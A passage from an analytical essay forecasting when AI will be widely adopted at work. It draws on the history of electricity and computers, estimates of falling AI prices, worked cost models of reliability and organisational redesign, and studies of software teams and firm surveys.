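The date for computers is even less certain. American labour productivity began to grow faster in about 1997, 16 years after the IBM PC was released, which suggests that many firms had reorganised by then. By 2003, 22 years after the release, 56% of workers used a computer at work. The same 16 to 22 years after ChatGPT's release would be 2038 to 2044.

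The two cases suggest a starting range of about 15 to 30 years after ChatGPT's release, or roughly 2038 to 2052. Computers should count for more than electricity because most offices can adopt AI, as they did computers, without new buildings. The central estimate should therefore be nearer 20 years than 25, in the early 2040s.

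## Measure the push from falling prices and better models

The starting ranges come from electricity and computers, and on most measures AI's price is falling faster than theirs did. A lower price speeds adoption by making more tasks worth automating. If AI saves a firm $5 on each invoice it sorts, the firm won't pay $8 per invoice to use it, but it will pay 50 cents. Better models also do tasks that AI could not do before at any price.

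*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) combines both effects in one equation:

p = ωf(q) − δt

Here p is the price of a token, t is the number of tokens that buyers want at that price, and q is the quality of the model. The function f(q) rises with quality because a better model can do a wider range of tasks, and ω and δ are positive constants. Solving for t gives (ωf(q) − p)/δ, so buyers want more tokens when the price falls or quality rises. The straight-line form is only an assumption, but it shows why price cuts eventually have little effect. Once p is small compared with ωf(q), even a 90% cut barely increases use, while a better model still increases it.

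### AI's price beside electricity and computing

In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes their method. They took five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) in mathematics, science and puzzles, and found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date, counting all the tokens the model used. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

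The table sets their estimate beside the older price series they used for comparison. The halving times follow from the yearly rates.

| Technology | Period | Yearly fall in price | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for American homes | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 14 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 4.7 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 1.7 years |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 1.1 years |
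| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 3 months |

Home electricity became roughly fifty times cheaper over those 81 years. At thirteenfold a year, AI would match that in about 18 months.

Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that they are comparing unlike things. A kilowatt-hour in 1970 was much the same product as in 1900, while AI services vary and keep changing. They also have only three years of AI data, from the start of its commercial life, compared with decades of data for the other technologies.

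Adoption time also doesn't shrink in proportion to how fast prices fall, so forecasters shouldn't convert a price ratio directly into a shorter lag. On a log scale, the price of computing fell eight or nine times as fast as the price of electricity. Yet both took roughly two decades to reach the halfway mark in workplaces, counting from the first popular computers of 1977 and the Niagara power line. The comparison is rough because it uses the household price of electricity, which factories didn't pay.

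### Conflicting measures of the fall

Other estimates of AI's yearly price decline range from 40% to 900-fold. The highest comes from earlier work by Epoch AI, which tracked the price per token of reaching performance milestones on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Yearly declines across all the milestones ranged from ninefold to 900-fold, and the fastest were the most recent.

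Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) concedes that those figures are not ideal evidence. They leave out the extra tokens that "thinking" models use. Developers can also tune a small, cheap model to do well on a familiar benchmark, which makes the fall in price look larger than it is for ordinary work.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for the extra tokens. They multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark, and fitted this equation to data from April 2024 to November 2025:

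log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), accounts for the fact that scores can't exceed 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in cost over time at a constant score. For models at the frontier of price and performance, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mathematics test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold, but it rests on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

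Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 list prices and estimated a capability score, θ, for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The main equation resembles the one above, but its price is per token and it includes models that are not especially good value:

log(price per token) = α + βθ + δₜ + ε

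The term δₜ shows how the price of a given capability changes from month to month, and ε is the part of the price that the equation doesn't explain. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The price of any one model fell by only 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so buyers gained because new models offered more capability at similar prices. Zhu found no fall in the first seven months of 2026. But Willison (2026) reports in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July, so a pause of a few months may not mean much.

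Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the data didn't show whether it had fallen or risen, and Zhu withdrew the result in the paper's first version. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman identified as the cheapest for some level of performance. Zhu's result therefore doesn't contradict their thirteenfold figure.

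The estimates differ in large part because they describe different buyers. A firm that builds a product on one model and never switches saves about 7% a year. If it moves to newer models at typical prices, it pays about 40% less each year for the same capability. A developer with a fixed task who always switches to the cheapest adequate model could cut the cost to a fifth or less.

Costs also fall faster for newer capabilities. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Emberson and Roodman found the cost of a given score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and by 32% a quarter two years later. The slower rate still cuts the cost nearly fivefold a year.

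Zhu's figure of 40% a year is probably closer to what ordinary employers experience, because few of them shop around. Carollo and colleagues cite data showing that fewer than 6% of the businesses that Ramp covers use platforms associated with open-weight models, which are often the cheap option. Those models have gained share quickly on services that route requests between models, but customers of these services tend to be sophisticated, heavy users. A 40% annual fall in price is about 1.7-fold, only a little faster than computing's long-run rate of 1.51-fold.

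### Why bills rise while tokens get cheaper

Many buyers want the best model rather than last year's performance at a lower price. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model on a benchmark rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. To explain this, they give an example in which the price of inference falls tenfold, but a model needs a hundred times as much inference to score one percentage point higher. Running the best model then costs ten times as much, even though achieving the old score costs a tenth of what it did.

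When inference spending is held constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast as the measured progress suggests. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and software, so better models do not always require more spending.

Agents also raise bills because they make many requests to finish one task. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* reports that the research firm Gartner expects the inference cost of a process run by agents to rise more than fivefold by 2028, despite efficiency gains. A larger bill isn't necessarily worse value. An agent that costs $20 instead of $2 but does a day's work instead of ten minutes' is cheaper relative to the labour it replaces.

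The price per token can also understate how much the cost of a task has fallen. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that result with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost was about a third as much.

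Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, thinks high inference costs will persist. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but somebody has to pay for inference every time a model is used. Ord argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, improves them largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well. If so, newer abilities would stay expensive to use.

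Epoch AI accepts much of this but points out that the cost of any given ability falls quickly after it first appears. In its hypothetical example, using AI to reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 at first. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The fall could slow, because models below a certain size probably lack strong general abilities, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle. Shortages of chips or power could also interrupt it. But on this evidence, price delays the use of a new ability by a few years at most.

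### How buyers respond to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, total spending rises as the price falls. Rising AI revenue doesn't prove that the elasticity is above one, because the models improved over the same period and would have attracted more buyers even at a constant price.

Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) calls the response to price perhaps the most obvious open question about this market. It also warns that buyers may respond differently to a brief discount than to a lasting price drop. Fradkin, Mert Demirer and others have since studied usage data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. These data can show how existing customers choose, but they reveal little about how many insurers or builders would start using AI if it became cheaper.

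Price only partly determines which models existing customers use. Demirer, Fradkin and their co-authors found wide differences in price between models of comparable capability. Fradkin had earlier found that expensive models can keep substantial demand, and that two of Google's Gemini models brought new use to OpenRouter without obviously taking it from rivals. But across 56 models on OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu found that the quality-adjusted price fell faster when weighted by use, which suggests that customers moved towards better value.

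Price is already a minor barrier to weekly use of AI at work, the first of the two milestones. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and a price cut can't attract someone who could already use the product for free. A cut can let the provider put a better model in the free version, but then the model's quality attracts the new user.

### Capability and reliability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. In its September 2026 figures, the best score was 167, for GPT-6 Astra, up from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. The index ranks models well, but it is hard to say what 17 points are worth to an employer. The size of such gaps may also depend on which benchmarks are included. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that might have leaked into training data, the models' ranking on Zhu's own scale hardly changed, but the gaps between them did, which reduced the estimated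 fall in price.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months after 3.7 Sonnet. METR has since lowered its recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 it warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had by then reached that level. The trend up to that point is impressive, but METR can no longer measure precisely how far it has continued.

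Employers usually need more than a 50% chance of success. Reliability also falls as work gets longer, because a mistake at any step can spoil the result. If each step of a ten-step job goes right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time. A model that sometimes does remarkable work may still be useless for a routine job if nobody can predict which attempts will fail.

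In November 2026, a high benchmark score still didn't mean that a model could dependably do an employee's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test of six models on real tasks from its own staff. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on its index. The tasks came from only one research organisation, and a model can be worth using long before it meets that standard.

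### When price stops being the limit

A worked example shows how much each kind of improvement is worth. Suppose a task costs $60 when a person does it. An AI run costs $2, a person's review of the result costs $15, and 20% of runs fail and have to be redone by hand for $60. The average cost of the AI route is

C = a + r + (1 − s)L

where a is the price of the run, r is the cost of review, s is the success rate and L is the cost of labour. Here that gives $2 + $15 + 0.2 × $60 = $29, less than half the cost of doing the task by hand.

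Cutting the AI price by 90% would save $1.80. Raising the success rate from 80% to 95% would save $9, because only 5% of runs would need redoing. Even a free model would save only $2, the same as raising the success rate by a little over three percentage points. A higher success rate could also reduce the $15 spent on review, since a firm might check only a sample of results once failures became rare. Fuel was a similarly small cost for the mill owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors.

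The example assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, and it leaves out the cost of redesigning the work. Both make the AI route look better than it is, and a lower token price would not fix either problem.

Long agent runs can reverse the result. Suppose a larger job costs $600 by hand, an agent's attempt costs $300, review costs $50, and 40% of attempts fail.

| | Short task | Long agent run |
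|---|---|---|
| Cost by hand | $60 | $600 |
| AI run | $2 | $300 |
| Review | $15 | $50 |
| Average cost of redoing failures | $12 | $240 |
| Total for the AI route | $29 | $590 |
| Saving if the AI price falls by 90% | $1.80 | $270 |
| Saving if the success rate rises by 15 points | $9 | $90 |

The long run is barely worth trying at $590, and a 90% price cut would bring it down to $320. That price cut saves more money than 15 extra points of reliability would whenever the AI run costs more than a sixth as much as the labour it replaces, which is $10 for the short task and $100 for the long one.

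Price therefore matters more for redesigned work, the second milestone, than for weekly use, because an employer is more likely to reorganise around an agent that can take over a whole job. But if the cost of a given ability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, then after one year an employer that switches models will pay $30 to $60 for a run that used to cost $300, and the 40% of attempts that fail will be a larger expense than the price of the runs.

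## Estimate how long organisations need to change

An employer that buys an AI tool still has most of the work of changing its output ahead of it. It must also pay for training, data, software and redesigned work, and a new technology yields little without them. Economists call this spending complementary investment. Much of it is staff time, so firms' accounts rarely list it separately.

### From purchase to changed output

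Suppose an insurer buys an AI agent to settle simple claims for broken windscreens. The agent needs policy records, repair prices and past claims, which may sit in several old systems. To redesign the process, managers have to decide which claims the agent handles, when it passes one to a person, and who approves payment. The insurer then has to test the agent on real claims while staff check every result, because nobody knows yet which claims it gets wrong. Staff need training to spot its errors. Some claims handlers will become reviewers, while others will move to harder claims or leave. Handlers, their managers, the IT department and perhaps a union all have to accept these changes.

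The table uses made-up durations to show which steps can overlap.

| Step | Months needed | Must wait for | Runs from month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get access to data | 6 | – | 0 to 6 |
| Redesign the process | 4 | – | 0 to 4 |
| Reach agreement on new roles | 8 | Redesign | 4 to 12 |
| Test, with staff checking every result | 6 | Data and redesign | 6 to 12 |
| Train staff | 2 | Redesign | 10 to 12 |
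| Move people into new roles | 6 | Agreement, testing and training | 12 to 18 |

The steps add up to 32 months, but the insurer finishes in 18 because some of them run in parallel. If AI did the data work in one month instead of six, testing would end in month 10, but the talks about roles would still last until month 12, so the project would still take 18 months. If the insurer also halved the length of the talks, it would finish in 16. Speeding up one step often saves little time because another step then holds up the project.

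### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment also distorts productivity statistics, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve*. When employees spend a year redesigning a process, statisticians count their wages as a cost but mostly don't count the new process as something the firm has produced, so measured productivity is too low at first. Once the new process helps the firm produce more, statisticians count the extra output but not the asset behind it, so productivity appears to grow faster than it does. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

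A simplified version of the mechanism is:

measured productivity = Y / L

corrected productivity = (Y + I) / (L + rK)

Y is the output that statisticians count, and L is the cost of labour and ordinary equipment. I is the value of the uncounted assets the firm creates that year, such as new procedures and skills. K is the total value of such assets in use, and r is the yearly cost of using each dollar's worth of them.

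A hypothetical firm spends $10 million a year on labour and equipment. For two years, it puts a tenth of its resources into redesigning its work, which creates assets worth $2 million. It starts using these assets in the third year, at a yearly cost of 25% of their value.

| | Output counted (Y) | Uncounted assets created (I) | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
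| Before the project | $10m | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | $9m | $1m a year | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Year 3 | $11.5m | 0 | 1.15 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%. In fact productivity was flat for two years and then rose by about 10%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted US productivity figures to include uncounted assets related to computer hardware and software, and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. An earlier draft, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. The gap was still growing more than two decades after the IBM PC came out, which suggests that firms were still investing heavily in ways to use computers. Software also kept changing over that period, so firms were absorbing new inventions as well as the original one.

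Because of the J-curve, flat productivity figures are weak evidence against the fast view. But a technology that never raised productivity would look much the same in its early years, and the theory includes no estimate of how long the dip should last. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effect on aggregate American productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Data from inside firms are more useful for estimating how long organisations need to change.

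### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure progress by pull requests merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. Conditions for adopting AI were unusually good, since the company put no limit on how much its engineers could use the main AI tools.

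In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The increase took ten months, and little changed when the company announced its target.

He and colleagues estimated AI's part in the increase by comparing each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. They removed company-wide trends by comparing these changes with those of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about double after nine months. Their more cautious main estimate is a 46% gain at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods gave only 14% and 18%, and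 neither result was clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The extra code left each reviewer with about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the company's total rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company turned to AI for much of the reviewing.

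| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against slower damage, such as code that nobody will understand well enough to repair in two years.

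The age of the code also mattered. AI use raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The newer codebases also use more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason. Most large employers depend on old systems, so their gains may be closer to 12%.

This case gives the fast view some support because a company doubled its chosen measure and rebuilt its review process in under a year. But He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average, and they didn't measure whether customers got twice as much useful software.

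### How the bottleneck moves

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains through stages of work closer to the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows their estimates of the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

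| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. This comparison slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the team did not estimate any effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

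Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at each later stage. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and that human work is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, they would be useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. With equal weights, which is a simplifying assumption, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula for a single stage:

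Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is the output of the stage, A is the work that AI passes to it, and H is the human effort there, all set to 1 at the start. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Raising A tenfold raises output by 26%, and further increases in A add almost nothing. If the firm also increases H by half, perhaps by moving programmers into testing, together the two increases raise output by 89%.

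Customers can be a bottleneck too. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't show which.

These results probably apply best to small, public software projects. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, which employees can start using without searching an app store.

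### What most firms report

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Although 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

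Output may have changed even if profits are flat. If rivals all use AI to cut costs, competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices. But a simpler explanation, consistent with the view that AI will spread slowly, is that employees save time on single tasks and their organisations haven't reorganised to use it.

Respondents' answers about redesign fit that explanation. Tinkoff and colleagues single out the 6% of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant. Nearly three quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. Redesign may have raised profits, or successful firms may have had more money and skilled managers for redesign. McKinsey sells advice on reorganising companies, so it has an interest in concluding that redesign raises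 profits.

Across the two groups, roughly 28% of organisations that use AI say they have redesigned workflows. That is far above the 3% of tasks in which most of the workers who do them use AI. A respondent could say yes after changing only a few workflows, but the second milestone requires an employer to depend on AI in its main line of business.

Roles are also changing more slowly than managers expect. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Some firms may have reassigned people instead, which would also count as redesign.

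At a US Federal Reserve conference on AI, productivity and jobs in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, economists told the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, that firms set the pace of AI adoption, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). The article describes AI use as "wide but shallow". The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* quotes Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-leads the Fed's task force on AI, as saying that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by the size of AI's economic impact. Some panellists were more optimistic about speed in the United States. The Straits Times' *US Fed’s Warsh says emerging technologies to have ‘significant impact’* reports a discussion of whether the country might outgrow other economies because it applies new technology and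 methods so quickly. All of these views are informed opinions rather than new measurements.

### Whether new firms can replace slow ones

AI could still spread quickly even if existing firms change slowly, because firms built around AI can take their customers. A new insurer would have no old records to connect and no claims handlers to reassign. It could design its process for agents from the start and skip most of the steps in the 18-month example. He and colleagues found larger gains in newer code, which fits this argument, though they studied only one company.

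There is little evidence that new suppliers are already taking business from older ones. Demirer and colleagues cite a study of a stock-image marketplace where generative AI greatly expanded supply and crowded out existing sellers. They also cite research showing that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. In the app marketplaces, total use didn't grow despite the many new entrants. Images, books and apps are also easy markets to enter, whereas a new hospital or bank needs premises or capital, customers' trust and often a licence.

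Software vendors face competition from their own customers. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. That could change the software industry quickly, but customers don't have to redesign their main business to do it.

There is little good evidence on how quickly new firms replaced old ones after earlier technologies arrived, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea. If firms built around AI employ 1% of an industry's workers and double their share every two years, they will employ half after about 11 years, or just under six if their share doubles every year. Few industries could sustain either pace, because new firms must keep finding customers and managers as they grow.

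Displacement would also affect output before it affected the second milestone, which counts employees. If a redesigned firm of 20 people takes the business of a firm of 400, all those customers now buy from a redesigned firm, but only 20 more people work for one.

Competition can speed up change even when no firm is replaced, because the threat of losing customers gives managers a reason to push through an unpopular reorganisation. In the survey, the share of big firms scaling agents rose by 13 percentage points in a year, which suggests that they are responding to something. The results don't suggest that smaller firms in general are overtaking them, although a survey of established organisations would probably miss many start-ups.

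### The delay this adds

An employer with modern systems, work that is easy to check and willing staff will probably take one to two years to go from buying AI tools to depending on them in its main business. The software company that He and colleagues studied had most of these advantages and needed ten months to reach a target for one stage of its work. A large employer with old records and several groups to persuade could easily need three to seven years. These estimates are judgements based on a few cases, mostly in software.

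Employers also start at different times, which can delay the milestone more than the work inside each firm does. Ming Lu, an adviser at the investment firm KKR, writes in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026) that enterprise resource planning systems, which combine a company's accounts, stock and purchasing, took 33 years to reach 57% of American firms. Few firms can have taken that long to install one, so most of that time probably passed before they began. The figure may also include small firms with little need for such software.

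The starting range for the second milestone, 2038 to 2052, already includes organisational delay, because factories and offices also had to reorganise around electricity and computers. Adding another three to seven years would count that delay twice. If the typical worker's employer began a serious redesign in 2030 and took five years, the country would reach the milestone in about 2035. If that employer started in 2038 instead, the date would be about 2043. These dates support moving the early end of the range to about 2035 but leaving the central estimate in the early 2040s, since most firms have yet to report any effect on profit.

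Several things could shorten the delay. Eastwood reports that Mert Demirer advises making teams smaller and moving people and money to the later stages where work piles up. Employers could also begin talks about roles while still cleaning up their data, and promise that nobody will lose a job during the test period. AI may take over some of the integration work.

More reliable models would probably help most, because the insurer in the example could then check only a sample of claims. But it would first need a record of how often the agent fails. If the agent makes a serious mistake once in 2,000 claims and the insurer handles 500 a month, the insurer will see only about three such mistakes a year, and a major update to the model could force it to start counting again.

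## Test whether AI can speed its own adoption

One argument that AI will spread faster than earlier technologies is that it can help install itself. A mill owner switching to electricity had to find people to study the accounts and redraw the floor plan, because a dynamo could do neither. If AI removes most of the human work behind past delays, forecasts based on electricity and computers put its adoption too late.

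People make three claims about how AI could speed its own adoption, and the evidence for them differs a lot. The most modest is that AI makes its own integration cheaper. A stronger claim is that AI can join a firm as a drop-in worker, which would learn a job as a new employee does, so the firm wouldn't have to redesign the work. Some go further and expect AI to run whole firms, which could take customers from existing firms that never changed.

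### Cheaper integration

*Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, a 2024 essay, used the history of steam and electricity to predict that AI's transition would take decades. One reader replied that fitting a new technology into a business takes a certain number of hours of skilled engineering, so the wait shrinks if AI can supply the hours. As a formula, this might be

T = E / (H + A) + D

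T is the length of the project in months and E is the engineering it needs, in hours. Each month, people supply H hours and AI does the equivalent of A hours. D is the time spent on decisions that engineers can't make, such as approving a budget.

Suppose a project needs 5,400 hours of work, three engineers together supply 450 hours a month, and decisions take another six months. Without AI, the project takes 18 months. If AI works alongside the engineers and does nine times as much work as they do, the project takes just over seven months. Making AI ten times more productive than that saves about one more month, because the decisions still take six.

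### The drop-in worker argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks that slow diffusion is mostly an excuse. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he notes that companies hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell who is good and bad hires are expensive. He argues that an AI with human abilities would be easier to take on, because it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and share what other copies had learned, and the firm could start another copy of a model it had already vetted. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he reasons that firms would pay trillions for such a system. Because they pay far less, he concludes that the models lack the necessary abilities. He put the gap at four orders of magnitude, but Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of about $10 billion around then, so the gap was nearer three.

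Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who says that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to integrate into an economy immediately. Byrnes says artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, will be able to do it the same way.

The analogy works best for an unusual kind of immigrant. In the discussion under the 2024 essay, one reader doubted that the median immigrant integrates much within months, and said that one who lands a senior job at a bank is a rare exception. Another answered that most immigrants have to find work quickly to eat. Both can be right, since immigrants can find work that doesn't use all their skills. Duleep, Jaeger and McHenry, in *On Immigration and Native Entrepreneurship*, build a theory around immigrants whose skills don't transfer at once and who therefore lose less by learning new ones.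 Immigrants also move into roles that employers already know how to supervise and pay for, while an AI worker would have no such role, at least at first.

Patel expects AI to spread slowly until it can learn on the job as well as people do, which he thinks may take another five to ten years, and then to spread much faster. He considers learning on the job the main ability AI lacks, and gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that developers could easily train a model to do that. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and her job includes many other small judgements, so training a model separately for each would cost more than it saved. If Patel is right, today's adoption curve is a poor guide to the later pace.

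### What nobody has written down

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how people use AI at work, replies, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that much of what makes firms work is unwritten. If staff at an insurance office have only told each other which garage pads its bills, or whose approval really counts, an AI can't get that information even by reading every file in the office.

New employees don't know these things either, but they learn them. Patel's own video editors spend months learning his and his audience's tastes. He and Mollick agree that a useful worker has to acquire local knowledge and that current models do this badly. They disagree about how much a better model would help. It could ask colleagues questions, watch them work, and share what it learned with its other copies. But it would depend on people with the time and willingness to explain, and it would have to start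 again at the next firm.

This is also a reason not to generalise from programming. As Patel points out, a codebase already contains much of what a new programmer needs to know, and few other jobs have a similar written record.

### Amodei's middle position

In February 2026 Patel put his argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei answered that slow diffusion is real and that the models' limits aren't its only cause. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

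Amodei's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer can just start using it, so developers at a big company have no technical reason to adopt it later than those at a start-up. Yet start-ups adopt such products many months before, say, a large food business does. The large company has to satisfy its lawyers and its security and compliance staff. Its leaders may have to justify spending $50 million, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will get the tool. He adds that many large firms are taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process because they want the tool so much.

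This comparison is useful because the product and the job are the same and only the organisation differs. But it comes from someone who sells the product, and it covers adoption rather than redesigned work. It also suggests that an organisation's size delays adoption by months, far less than the decades in the slow view.

Amodei is less sure about what happens after adoption. He has a hunch, at roughly even odds, that AI will match a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or possibly five, though he doubts it would take that long. The best evidence of his uncertainty is that he won't buy enough computing for the fastest case, because being wrong by a single year could bankrupt Anthropic.

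### Citadel's objection

The trading firm Citadel Securities made the opposing case the same month, in response to an essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah that imagined an economic crisis caused by AI in 2028. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the essay had gripped Wall Street.

Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) sums up the objection as "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." Even if AI could improve itself, firms would still need equipment, energy, official approval and time to reorganise. Citadel expects AI adoption to follow the same S-curve as past technologies, slowing as integration costs rise and the remaining adopters have less to gain. Its main evidence is survey data in which daily use of AI at work had stayed roughly stable.

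The quoted sentence is correct, because better models don't guarantee faster adoption. But they could speed it up by doing the integration work that used to hold firms back. The historical S-curves can't show what happens when a technology does part of the installing, because people installed all the technologies behind them. Stable daily use could mean that organisations are slow or that the models aren't good enough to use every day, so it doesn't settle the question either.

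### How to tell missing capability from slow diffusion

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing people who have the same model but face different organisational barriers. A freelancer, for example, doesn't need a committee's permission and has no colleagues to retrain.

| | Freelancers hand the task to AI | Freelancers still do it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Large firms hand it to AI** | Neither explanation applies | Large firms gain more, or can afford more |
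| **Large firms still do it by hand** | Organisations are slow | The models probably can't do it well enough |

Suppose freelance bookkeepers let AI sort 40% of their invoices and large firms let it sort 10%. Organisational delay could then explain the 30-point gap. Missing capability could explain at most the 60% that freelancers still sort themselves. The share it actually explains would be lower, because some freelancers keep to old habits or haven't tried the newest model.

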